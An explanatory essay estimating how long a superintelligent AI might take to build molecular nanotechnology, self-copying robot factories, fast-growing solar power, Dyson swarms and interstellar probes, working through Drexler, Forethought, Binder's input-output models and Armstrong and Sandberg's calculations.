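In the best-known version of Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI orders custom proteins by email and then builds better tools in stages. The proteins form an artificial ribosome that the AI controls with sound. The ribosome makes second-stage machines, which make third-stage machines, which make diamond-like ones. Drexler's book also divides the path into four stages: molecules that assemble themselves in liquid; simple machines that work in liquid; machines with a dry, inert interior that can make diamond-like material; and the full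 factory. So the optimists also expect several generations of tools, and differ from the pessimists mainly in how long they think each one would take.

### The argument for years of laboratory work

Titotal guessed in 2023 that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it could ever work. Some readers complained that this estimate missed the point because it does not account for an intelligence explosion. Titotal also considered much more capable AI, but expected it to speed up progress less than enthusiasts think, because people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment.

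The essay also noted that good quantum simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A reader answered that this isn't long for a patient AI. That is true of a single simulation, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the system. For the most accurate methods in wide use, it grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large needs about 128 times as much computation. A computer a million times as powerful could handle only about seven times as many electrons. With density functional theory, the less demanding method behind much of the work on diamond, computation grows with about the third power, so the same computer could handle a hundred times as many. But the method's errors can be larger than the differences in energy that determine which reaction happens.

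In an online debate about titotal's work, the head of a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology said that no amount of intelligence could avoid years of experiments. The commenter said that published simulations had made very precise predictions about diamond-building reactions, but the reactions then didn't go as expected in the laboratory. The commenter also said that helium was the largest thing anyone could simulate well enough.

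The remark about helium is greatly exaggerated. Chemists routinely apply seventh-power methods to molecules with a dozen atoms or more, and in 2013 a group used an approximate version on a whole protein of 644 atoms. A narrower problem is that these methods work best on stable molecules. A tool that transfers atoms has to stretch bonds until they break, and the standard versions become unreliable there.

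The commenter's comparison with AlphaFold is more persuasive. AlphaFold had well over a hundred thousand measured structures to learn from, and no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. A machine-learning model trained on less computationally intensive simulations would reproduce their errors, and its makers would have no measurements to check it against. Surfaces are also harder to simulate, because the outermost atoms of silicon or gold shift into new patterns that these simulations can miss.

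Another commenter asked whether 10,000 of the smartest engineers could design the technology if they had a billion years to think, limited computing and no useful experiments, and put their chances at about 40%. The head of the company said absolutely not, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison isn't a good one, because known physics determines how a carbon atom bonds, whereas nothing the engineers know determines the number of fingers. It fits better for unknowns such as which published measurements are wrong.

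A superintelligence with a laboratory could run experiments, so hardly anyone needs to settle what it could do by thought alone. The head of the company did not show that those experiments must take years. Human projects in this field have been slow partly because they were tiny. By the commenter's own account, no laboratory was equipped for the relevant work at the time of the debate. By 2026, at least one group had suitable tools.

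### Accuracy, generations and time

The delay depends on how often a design works the first time, how many generations of tools come before the factory, and how long each round of building and testing takes.

Suppose a new generation of tools depends on 50 new reactions. Researchers test all 50 side by side, keep the ones that work and redesign the rest for the next round. If each design has a 95% chance of working, they need about two rounds on average. At 50% they need about seven, and at 10% about 43. Simulation therefore has to be right a good part of the time, though not always. The calculation assumes that the reactions fail independently. Parts that work alone but not together would add rounds, while learning from failures would save some.

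The odds already look fairly good for proteins, at least for simple jobs such as sticking to a chosen target. Claude's designs did this for nearly every target tried. Building a protein machine that moves and positions other molecules is much harder, but laboratories can make a new protein within days or weeks and try many at once. Even before Claude's designs, Drexler argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AlphaFold and other AI tools for protein design had removed the obstacle that had held up his plan for 40 years. He still expects a long chain of developments, with several more generations of materials and devices after proteins. He thinks design will again be the bottleneck, so the speed of progress will depend on AI.

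Design may not be the only bottleneck. The Nottingham team's attempt on diamond failed because they couldn't see the surface, a problem better designs would not have solved. The hardest step is probably the move from soft, protein-based machines in water to stiff ones in a dry interior. Titotal asks why a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool more usefully than a computer-controlled microscope does, and how it would keep two sticky tools apart. Biological machines could have the advantage of numbers, since a test tube holds trillions of them, but they could only make products chemically simple enough for a wobbly arm.

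Each round may take less time as the tools improve, in which case the early rounds would take most of the total time. In a note on Rintamaki's review, Mark Friedenbach points out that microscopes place atoms slowly because large components move the tip, and that a nanoscale arm would not have this limit. The first working arms could also run huge numbers of test reactions and supply the measurements that simulations now lack.

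### Two sample schedules

The schedules below are illustrations, not forecasts. Both start with a superintelligence that has money and permission to use laboratories, and end with enough self-copying arms to make a kilogram an hour. Getting from one arm to 14 quadrillion takes about 54 doublings.

| Assumption | Short schedule | Long schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing laboratories | 4 weeks | 52 weeks |
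| Generations of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Rounds per generation | 2 | 7 |
| Time per round | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| All building and testing | 16 weeks | 546 weeks |
| Scaling up, 54 doublings | 8 weeks, at a day each | 54 weeks, at a week each |
| Total | 28 weeks | 652 weeks, or 12.5 years |

When the assumptions are changed one at a time, the length of each round has the largest effect on the short schedule. The schedule grows from 28 weeks to 36 with six generations instead of four, to 68 with seven rounds per generation, and to 116, or a little over two years, with 13 weeks per round. None of these pessimistic assumptions makes the delay very long by itself, but their effects multiply when combined.

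The long schedule also depends on whether better tools speed up the work. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, building and testing falls from 546 weeks to about 180, and the total falls to five and a half years.

Scaling up is a small part of either schedule. Drexler has written that the change could "unfold at the speed of new digital media" once the technology exists, and *My Critique Of Drexler* disputes that it would be so sudden. But even if each doubling took a week, going from one arm to a full factory would take only about a year. It would take longer if the early machines could not make all their own parts.

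Two weeks per round is plausible for proteins but optimistic for new tools that work on cold surfaces in a vacuum, because chemists first have to synthesise the tool molecule. Thirteen weeks seems slow for a superintelligence with many laboratories. At five weeks per round, five generations of four rounds each would take 100 weeks. Adding half a year to prepare laboratories and four months to scale up gives a little under three years. That is a reasonable middle guess, but there is so little evidence on the later generations that either column could be right.

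AGI without superintelligence would probably take longer. If titotal's estimate of 60 years is right and AI speeds up everything except waiting time by a factor of 40, the formula (T − W) / S + W gives 6.4 years with five years of waiting and 11.3 years with ten. These figures assume that Drexler's machines can work. If as few reactions are reliable as Smalley expected, a superintelligence might discover this within a year or two and build something else, perhaps machines based on improved proteins that don't make diamond.

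## Self-reproducing robots, factories and power supply

Both nanotechnology schedules end with machines copying themselves. Ordinary factories could also copy themselves if robots replaced their workers. They would do so far more slowly than molecular arms, but most of the machines they would need already exist.

Several other technologies depend on how soon this happens, because research that needs large equipment can't speed up fully until production speeds up too. Scanning a human brain within a few months, for example, would take far more microscopes than manufacturers now make. AI might design such a project in days, but the equipment might then take years to arrive.

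### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the growth of production into three stages: human labour directed by AI, robot factories and nanotechnology. Forethought expects this growth to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as they have trained it, whereas manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

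At first people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that this would double the average worker's output, that better management would triple output again, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it once more. Together these changes would raise output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold.

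A tenfold gain seems too high for much of heavy industry. A blast furnace that already runs day and night can't make ten times as much iron, however well its crew works. A gain that large is more plausible in construction and small workshops, where poor planning often leaves people and machines idle.

Once robots replace the manual workers, the main limit is how fast factories can make more factories and robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought uses American data to estimate how long a doubling would take with robot workers. In 2022 US manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (Forethought's text has billions, which must be a slip.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, they would match their original stock after

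5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought expects AI management to shorten this by a factor of two to four, which gives about a year or less.

The estimate assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. It leaves out the cost of labour, on the grounds that factories running day and night would make up for it. It also assumes that all output is reinvested. In a comment on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author noted that people now reinvest only about 20% of what they produce, and that at this rate each doubling would take five times as long. A doubling time of one year is therefore near the fast end, and Forethought also describes the first doublings as taking "a few years".

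Later doublings should take less time as manufacturers learn to build robots more cheaply. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times for each doubling of its growth rate. If the number doubles three times for each doubling of its growth rate, and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes six and a half weeks. The nine before it take a little over four years in total and multiply the number of robots about 500-fold.

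Forethought expects nanotechnology, if it works, to have doubling times of days or weeks, by analogy with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought first called this an upper bound on speed, but one author withdrew the claim in the comments because engineers might do better than evolution and because fruit flies can't rebuild an economy.

Another weakness of the analogy is that a rat colony doubles in six weeks when someone else supplies the grain, while a self-copying industry has to produce its own materials and energy. One commenter proposed breeding insect-like machines from designed DNA. A gram of them, doubling every two days, would grow to a trillion kilograms in 100 days, about twice the weight of all living people, but this calculation leaves out how they would be fed.

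### Robots in late 2026

Today's general-purpose robots handle short, familiar tasks well. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that the robot-control model VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of trials on short tasks with one arm, such as stacking cubes, and in 72% of trials that required two arms to work together. Longer jobs are harder because errors accumulate. A robot with a 92.5% chance of completing each step of a ten-step job would finish the whole job only 46% of the time.

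Small changes to a task can also make a robot fail. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a general control model, π0.5, in simulation. The model succeeded in 96% of trials when the instructions were reworded, but in only about 26% when the positions of objects were swapped or the task was changed. A method that steers the model while it runs raised success to 46% with swapped positions and 52% with changed tasks, but lowered it somewhat on the easier tests. The model evidently had skills that it did not normally use.

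Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not been in before. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56% of trials of tasks such as making beds and folding towels. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, which suggests that a shortage of data explains much of the difficulty. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that supplies about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, roughly one person's working year, for 100 simulated household activities.

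Shipments of humanoid robots are rising quickly from a very low base. According to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. It counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other counts for the same six months, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

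Few of these robots do industrial work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and education, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Based on Counterpoint's shipment total, about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Larger orders still depend on trials. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if the trials succeed.

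These results matter more for when robot factories could start than for how fast they would then multiply. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. On this view, machines have long had good enough hands but lack good control. The argument is fairly convincing, although remote jobs offer little practice at judging things by touch, so even very capable AI would probably need some training on real robots.

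### How fast an economy can copy itself

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates growth with *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder's model uses the latest detailed American tables, which cover 2017, and divides the economy into 398 industries. Binder then calculates a growth rate using a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

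An economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how this works. Each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. In a steelworks, a machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine factory, it makes two machines a year. To build one machine a year, the economy therefore needs half a machine's work in the steelworks and half a machine's work in the factory. One machine in all produces one new machine a year, so the maximum growth rate is

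g = 1 / (10/20 + 1/2) = 1 per year.

With continuous reinvestment, the number of machines doubles in ln 2 / g, or about eight months. If 20% of the machines wore out each year, g would fall to 0.8 and the doubling time would rise to about ten months. Building more steelworks would not speed up growth, because the economy couldn't use the extra steel.

For many industries, the same reasoning gives the equation

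x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Per unit of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and K the equipment it needs. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries, all with positive output, satisfies the equation.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 would double about once a year. The table gives the doubling time in months as he adds further costs and delays.

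| Costs included so far | Plants run as in 2017 | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computer chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. Without more workers, companies have little reason to build many more factories.

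Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference to growth. In his own model, the effect is larger. When plants run day and night, the tenfold rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though the economy would still grow far faster than it does today.

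The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if companies redesigned production for robots. Factories would no longer need offices or personnel departments. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when output doubles every year. Some old methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which suits an economy where labour is nearly free.

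Construction delays limit how far such improvements can go. Suppose capital produces k times its own value each year, and new capital takes L years to start working. The growth rate then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL).

With k = 1 and a delay of six months, the economy doubles in about 12 months. If capital becomes ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to about three months. Without the delay it would fall to 25 days. A very fast economy would therefore gain more from quicker construction than from better machines.

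### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to start doubling every year. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% now. The two-industry example shows why this causes a delay. Suppose 90 machines are in steelworks, 10 are in machine factories, and none can be moved. The economy has plenty of steel, but the 10 machines in the factories can build only 20 more in the first year. If each new machine is immediately used to make more machines, output is higher, but the first doubling still takes about 14 months. Later doublings take eight months.

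The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition with 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy. With plants running as they do now, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years. Adding six-month construction delays and a 50% savings rate lengthens the first doubling back to 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

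The model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year, far more than companies ship today. If companies ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments keep quadrupling every year, the total will pass 20 million in a little over four years, but few products keep growing that fast once the numbers are large.

Small industries can expand much sooner than the whole economy. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months because they start from a small base. The microscopes for a human brain scan would cost up to about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the world's yearly output. A government that wanted them badly enough could divert the money and factories without waiting for an industrial explosion, but projects that need several times the world's present energy supply would have to wait for one.

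### Solar panels that repay their energy in ten days

An economy that kept using today's fuels would soon run short of oil. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries, at the prices he expects for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about a year and a half. That estimate assumes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this is not nearly enough, so a reliable solar economy built with today's methods would probably grow even more slowly.

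The *energy payback time* of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, their growth rate could not exceed 1 divided by the payback time. Large solar installations today have a payback time of about a year.

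Binder, with help from Claude, also designed a solar power system that could copy itself quickly. Ordinary panels contain a lot of material because they have to survive outdoors for about 25 years, but his only has to last one, so it can be a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll the film out on the ground and pin it with steel staples. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store energy for the night, and aluminium lines would carry electricity 1,000 kilometres.

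Building this system takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt of average output. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and power lines. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is

0.90 / 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days.

The factories also take energy to build. Each panel has to repay a share of it, and that share is larger in a fast-growing economy, where the average factory is younger and has made fewer panels. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates for the factories lead to

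10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which means a doubling every 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days.

Some errors in the assumptions would not change the result much. For example, Binder assumes that delivery vehicles repay the energy used to build them about 19 times as fast as today's trucking industry does. Using today's figure instead raises the 13 days only to about 16, before any delays.

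Other parts of the design are harder to check. Nobody yet mass-produces the perovskite solar cells it uses, and researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst lasts hundreds of hours, not a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the power the world uses now. Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, and that companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost.

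Sixteen days is a limit on how fast this energy supply could double, not a forecast for the whole economy. The economy can't keep growing faster than its energy supply, but other industries might limit its growth much more. When Binder made energy free in a model based on 2017 methods, the doubling time fell from about seven months to five and a half months. Robots, chips and vehicles have longer supply chains than solar film, and he has not worked out how fast their production could grow with better technology.

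### Objections to the fast estimates

Robots may never learn some production tasks. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could expand 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which would take more than four years even if output doubled every year. He expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then. But if people still had to do one task in five, production could expand only fivefold. Robots often fail when something in a task changes, so one in five seems as likely a starting point as one in 20.

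A table with hundreds of industries can also hide a bottleneck inside one of them. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced computer chips would be very hard to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that building a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. The commenter doubted that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly. The American tables treat semiconductors as a single industry, but the machines that print the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Dutch company, ASML. An industry average is a poor guide to how fast that company and its suppliers could grow.

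The importance of chips depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, can replace 130 people, or about $3,300 per person. This assumption depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing power, the cost would be about $330,000 per person, and recovering it would take nearly five years of saved wages. Growth would then be much slower until AI became cheaper to run, though running costs have been falling by a factor of ten or more each year.

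Governments could restrict robots, but Binder thinks competition would make a ban hard to maintain, because companies would move to countries that allowed robots and those countries would become much richer. An American ban would not affect most of today's humanoid industry, since TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made nearly all of the humanoids produced in the first half of the year. But Binder is too quick to say that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need six to seven doublings to match the world's present output. At one to two years per doubling, that would take roughly 7 to 13 years, even if the country could buy the machines to start with. Rules in the few largest industrial countries could therefore delay an industrial explosion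 by many years, even if they couldn't prevent it.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks it provides very little evidence about how likely one is. This criticism is fair, because Binder's growth rates follow from the assumption that machines can replace every worker in production. The economists Trammell and Korinek, using a different approach, also find that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Both results assume full automation, so neither shows how likely it is to happen.

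The owners of the machines would also have to want this growth. When a reader asked Binder who would buy a car every other day, other commenters answered that owners might want more factories for an arms race, or to remake the world according to their beliefs. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of an initially equal rival that reinvested half. This pressure would weaken if one country or company got so far ahead that it had no serious rivals. But growth would still be fast with little reinvestment. Without construction delays, energy output in Binder's model doubles in under six years even when people consume 80% of what the economy produces.

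## Space probes and solar collectors around the Sun

An industry that kept doubling on Earth would eventually need more energy than the planet receives as sunlight. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much, so the largest projects people have sketched would collect its energy in space. A *Dyson swarm*, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a huge number of separate solar collectors around the Sun. A *self-replicating interstellar probe* is a machine that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them towards other stars. Nobody is close to building either, but the basic physics is simple enough to show how to estimate a date from a design.

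### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether aliens from other galaxies could have reached us by now. To answer this, they worked out how humans could travel between galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task that humans can do.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where half of it becomes solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The plan assumes that a third of the sunlight hitting a collector becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury would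 be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Processing the last of the material would take another five years, so the collectors would be complete after about 36 years.

A rough calculation shows why this is so fast. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the collectors have to supply 90 megajoules in total. Half of that kilogram becomes 0.13 square metres of collector, which delivers about 380 watts. The time it takes to repay the energy is

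90,000,000 / 380 ≈ 237,000 seconds, or 2.7 days.

The five years of processing therefore slow the swarm's growth far more than the energy does. In the formula for growth with construction delays, g = k × e^(−gL), a payback time of 2.7 days makes k about 135 per year. With L at five years, the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. Growing from the first square kilometre to full size takes about 55 doublings, or 39 years, which is close to the paper's result. The table shows the results for shorter processing times.

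| Time to turn material into collectors | Doubling time | 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 39 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10.5 years |
| 3 months | 25 days | 3.7 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years |

The number of doublings is much more certain than the time each would take. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) starts with a different design, a factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, and gets about 50 doublings. These would take a little over two years if each took 16 days, the doubling time Binder calculated for solar power on Earth, but 50 years if each took a year.

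### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg would use the finished swarm to send probes straight to every reachable galaxy, instead of hopping from star to star. Because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, faster probes could reach more galaxies, about 116 million at half the speed of light and 4.1 billion at 99% of it.

Each probe carries a *replicator*, the part that copies itself on arrival. They assume that it weighs 30 grams, partly because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. A fixed launcher near the Sun provides the speed, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for slowing down. The ratio of its mass at launch to its mass on arrival is

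e^(atanh(v/c) / u),

where v/c is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light and u measures the thrust it gets from its fuel. (The function atanh(v/c) is only slightly larger than v/c at half the speed of light.) For a nuclear fission engine u is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light requires a launch mass about a million times the final mass. A 30-gram replicator then needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

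Sending two such probes to each of the 116 million galaxies would take all of the swarm's power for half an hour. Fusion-powered probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light could reach 760 million galaxies, and launching them would take all of the swarm's power for six hours, hence the paper's title. These times are proportional to the weight of the replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, the paper's upper limit, the first launch would take 938 years and the second 11,400 years.

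Armstrong and Sandberg consider engine efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of their design. They assume a fission engine that captures 90% of the theoretical energy. If it captured only 50%, the same formula gives a probe of nearly 3,500 tonnes, a hundred times heavier, though the launches would still take only about two days. Dust could be a worse problem. They expect about one in 31 probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light to survive the longest journeys, so their design sends 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, the survival rate would fall to one in 31 to the tenth power, which is less than one in 700 trillion.

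### Known physics and assumed machines

| Step | Known physics | Assumed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling Mercury | The energy needed to pull the planet apart | Mines and factories that expand without human workers |
| Collecting power | The Sun's output | Collectors and beams that deliver a third of it |
| Launching probes | The energy of a given mass at a given speed | A launcher that wastes only half its energy |
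| Slowing down | The fuel needed for a given engine | A fission engine 90% as efficient as theory allows |
| Copying on arrival | Living things that copy themselves | A 30-gram machine that can do this on an asteroid |

The launcher may be the hardest of these machines to build. Even a launcher as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at more than 9,000 times Earth's gravity to bring it to half the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams could push a probe without a long barrel, but nobody has used them to launch anything close to this.

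The 31 years also begin only when the mining machines exist. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper shows that the project would be short once it started, but it gives very little indication of when that could be, because they say only that self-copying machines and AI could plausibly become available within the next few millennia.

### Epoch AI's proposal

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, asks for studies that estimate how long an AI would take to develop a specific technology, or what resources it would need. Before making the estimate, a researcher would define the technology concretely, such as an interstellar probe, and state what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they think and what machinery they control.

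Denain and Ho complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to build. A nuclear weapon, for example, is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it. They find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but they are less sure that a large supply of excellent workers would be enough to produce the most ambitious technologies within a couple of years.

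Denain and Ho respond to the objection that such studies already exist. They argue that most forecasts predict economic growth, which is little help in estimating when a particular technology will arrive, and they consider comparisons with fast-breeding animals weak evidence. Exploratory engineering comes closest, but it usually makes no assumptions about AI. The only public exception they could think of was Binder's solar power design.

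The same method is easy to apply to a Dyson swarm. Suppose the goal is a million times the world's present energy use, and the AI has already built mining machines and a square kilometre of panels on Mercury. The swarm then needs about 33 doublings, which take about 23 years if processing takes five years, but a little over six if AI cuts processing to one year. Better AI helps by shortening both the processing time and the unknown period before the first machines reach Mercury. A useful study would have to estimate both.

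Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest instead modelling a billion AIs that are each as good as the top human experts. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, and the study would at least show which abilities a superintelligence would need.

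The call for studies is recent. Binder's article on the industrial explosion came out a month after it, but covers the growth of the whole economy rather than the arrival of one technology. The LessWrong memo on whole-brain emulation is closer to what Denain and Ho want, but it doesn't show how its schedule would change if AI were less capable.

### The track record of exploratory engineering

Denain and Ho cite two past successes to argue that such calculations can be useful, though some people think the future is too uncertain for them. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His formula was a simpler version of the one used for the probes. To leave the Earth, a rocket has to reach about 11 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about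 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about one kilometre a second, that ratio would have to be more than 60,000.

The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites. Three satellites above the equator, each staying over the same point on the ground, could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. The first such satellite reached orbit 19 years later.

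Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to support their case, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. One failure is the space colonies that the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed in the 1970s. He thought the first, with room for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988. No law of physics ruled it out, but nobody paid for it.

The successes are also better evidence that people can predict designs than that they can predict dates. Clarke was right about the orbit, but early in 1945 he suggested that his satellites might be half a century away, which was an overestimate of about 30 years. Denain and Ho say that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than saying when it will exist. But the last step of their proposal is to estimate how long development would take, and Tsiolkovsky and Clarke give little reason to expect such estimates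 to be accurate.

### Design, first unit and completion

Denain and Ho quote the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would likely develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. How believable this is depends on whether "develop" means designing a spacecraft, building one that works, or completing a fleet.

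A design could come very soon after superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg produced an outline without AI, and the remaining work is mostly calculation, plus tests of parts such as engines and launchers.

The first working unit takes longer, because someone has to build it. Solar panels already work in space, so the hard part of a Dyson swarm is building a factory that can make collectors from rock. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that several large technology companies plan to run AI data centres in orbit, where panels can get stronger and steadier sunlight. Those companies would still build everything on Earth.

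The first probe could launch before the swarm is built. Accelerating a one-kilogram craft to 99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as the world uses in 17 hours, although a craft that light could not stop. A 35-tonne fission probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about as much as the world uses in 20 months. Engineers could test its replicator on a nearby asteroid. But the nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so the probe would take eight and a half years to get there, and its first report would take another four to come back. If the probe failed on arrival, each further attempt would add nearly 13 years.

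Completion time depends on the size of the project. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* describes 5.5 billion satellites around Mars that would match the world's 2019 energy use within fifty years of the start of construction. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass that output after about 11 years and eventually produce roughly seven trillion times as much. The Mars paper's 2021 preprint, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, gives easier access and landing as one reason to choose Mars over Mercury. It gives the collector area needed at Mars as 23 times that needed at Mercury, but the planets' average distances from the Sun imply about 15 times.

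Heat limits only the largest version. Mercury has to radiate away the heat from mining. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if it received all of the Sun's power, while most of its rock and metal melts at around 2,000 kelvin. If mining produced only as much heat as the energy it spent lifting material, a surface at 2,000 kelvin could radiate heat fast enough for the planet to be dismantled in about 850 years. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption of less efficient mining, it could take nine times as long.

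They argue that the details of the plan hardly matter, because exponential growth will complete the project within a few cycles. The heat limit is an exception, but it takes effect only about two decades into their schedule, when the swarm would supply about seven million times the energy the world uses now.

Lighter collectors would avoid most of the problem. The paper allows nearly four kilograms per square metre, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect the actual structure to be a very thin film on a frame. At a hundredth of that weight, 1% of Mercury would be enough, and the 850 years would fall to about 14. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes a "Dyson bubble" of reflectors that could weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre and hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. Enough reflectors to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance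 would weigh about 3% as much as the asteroid belt, so nobody would need to dismantle a planet.

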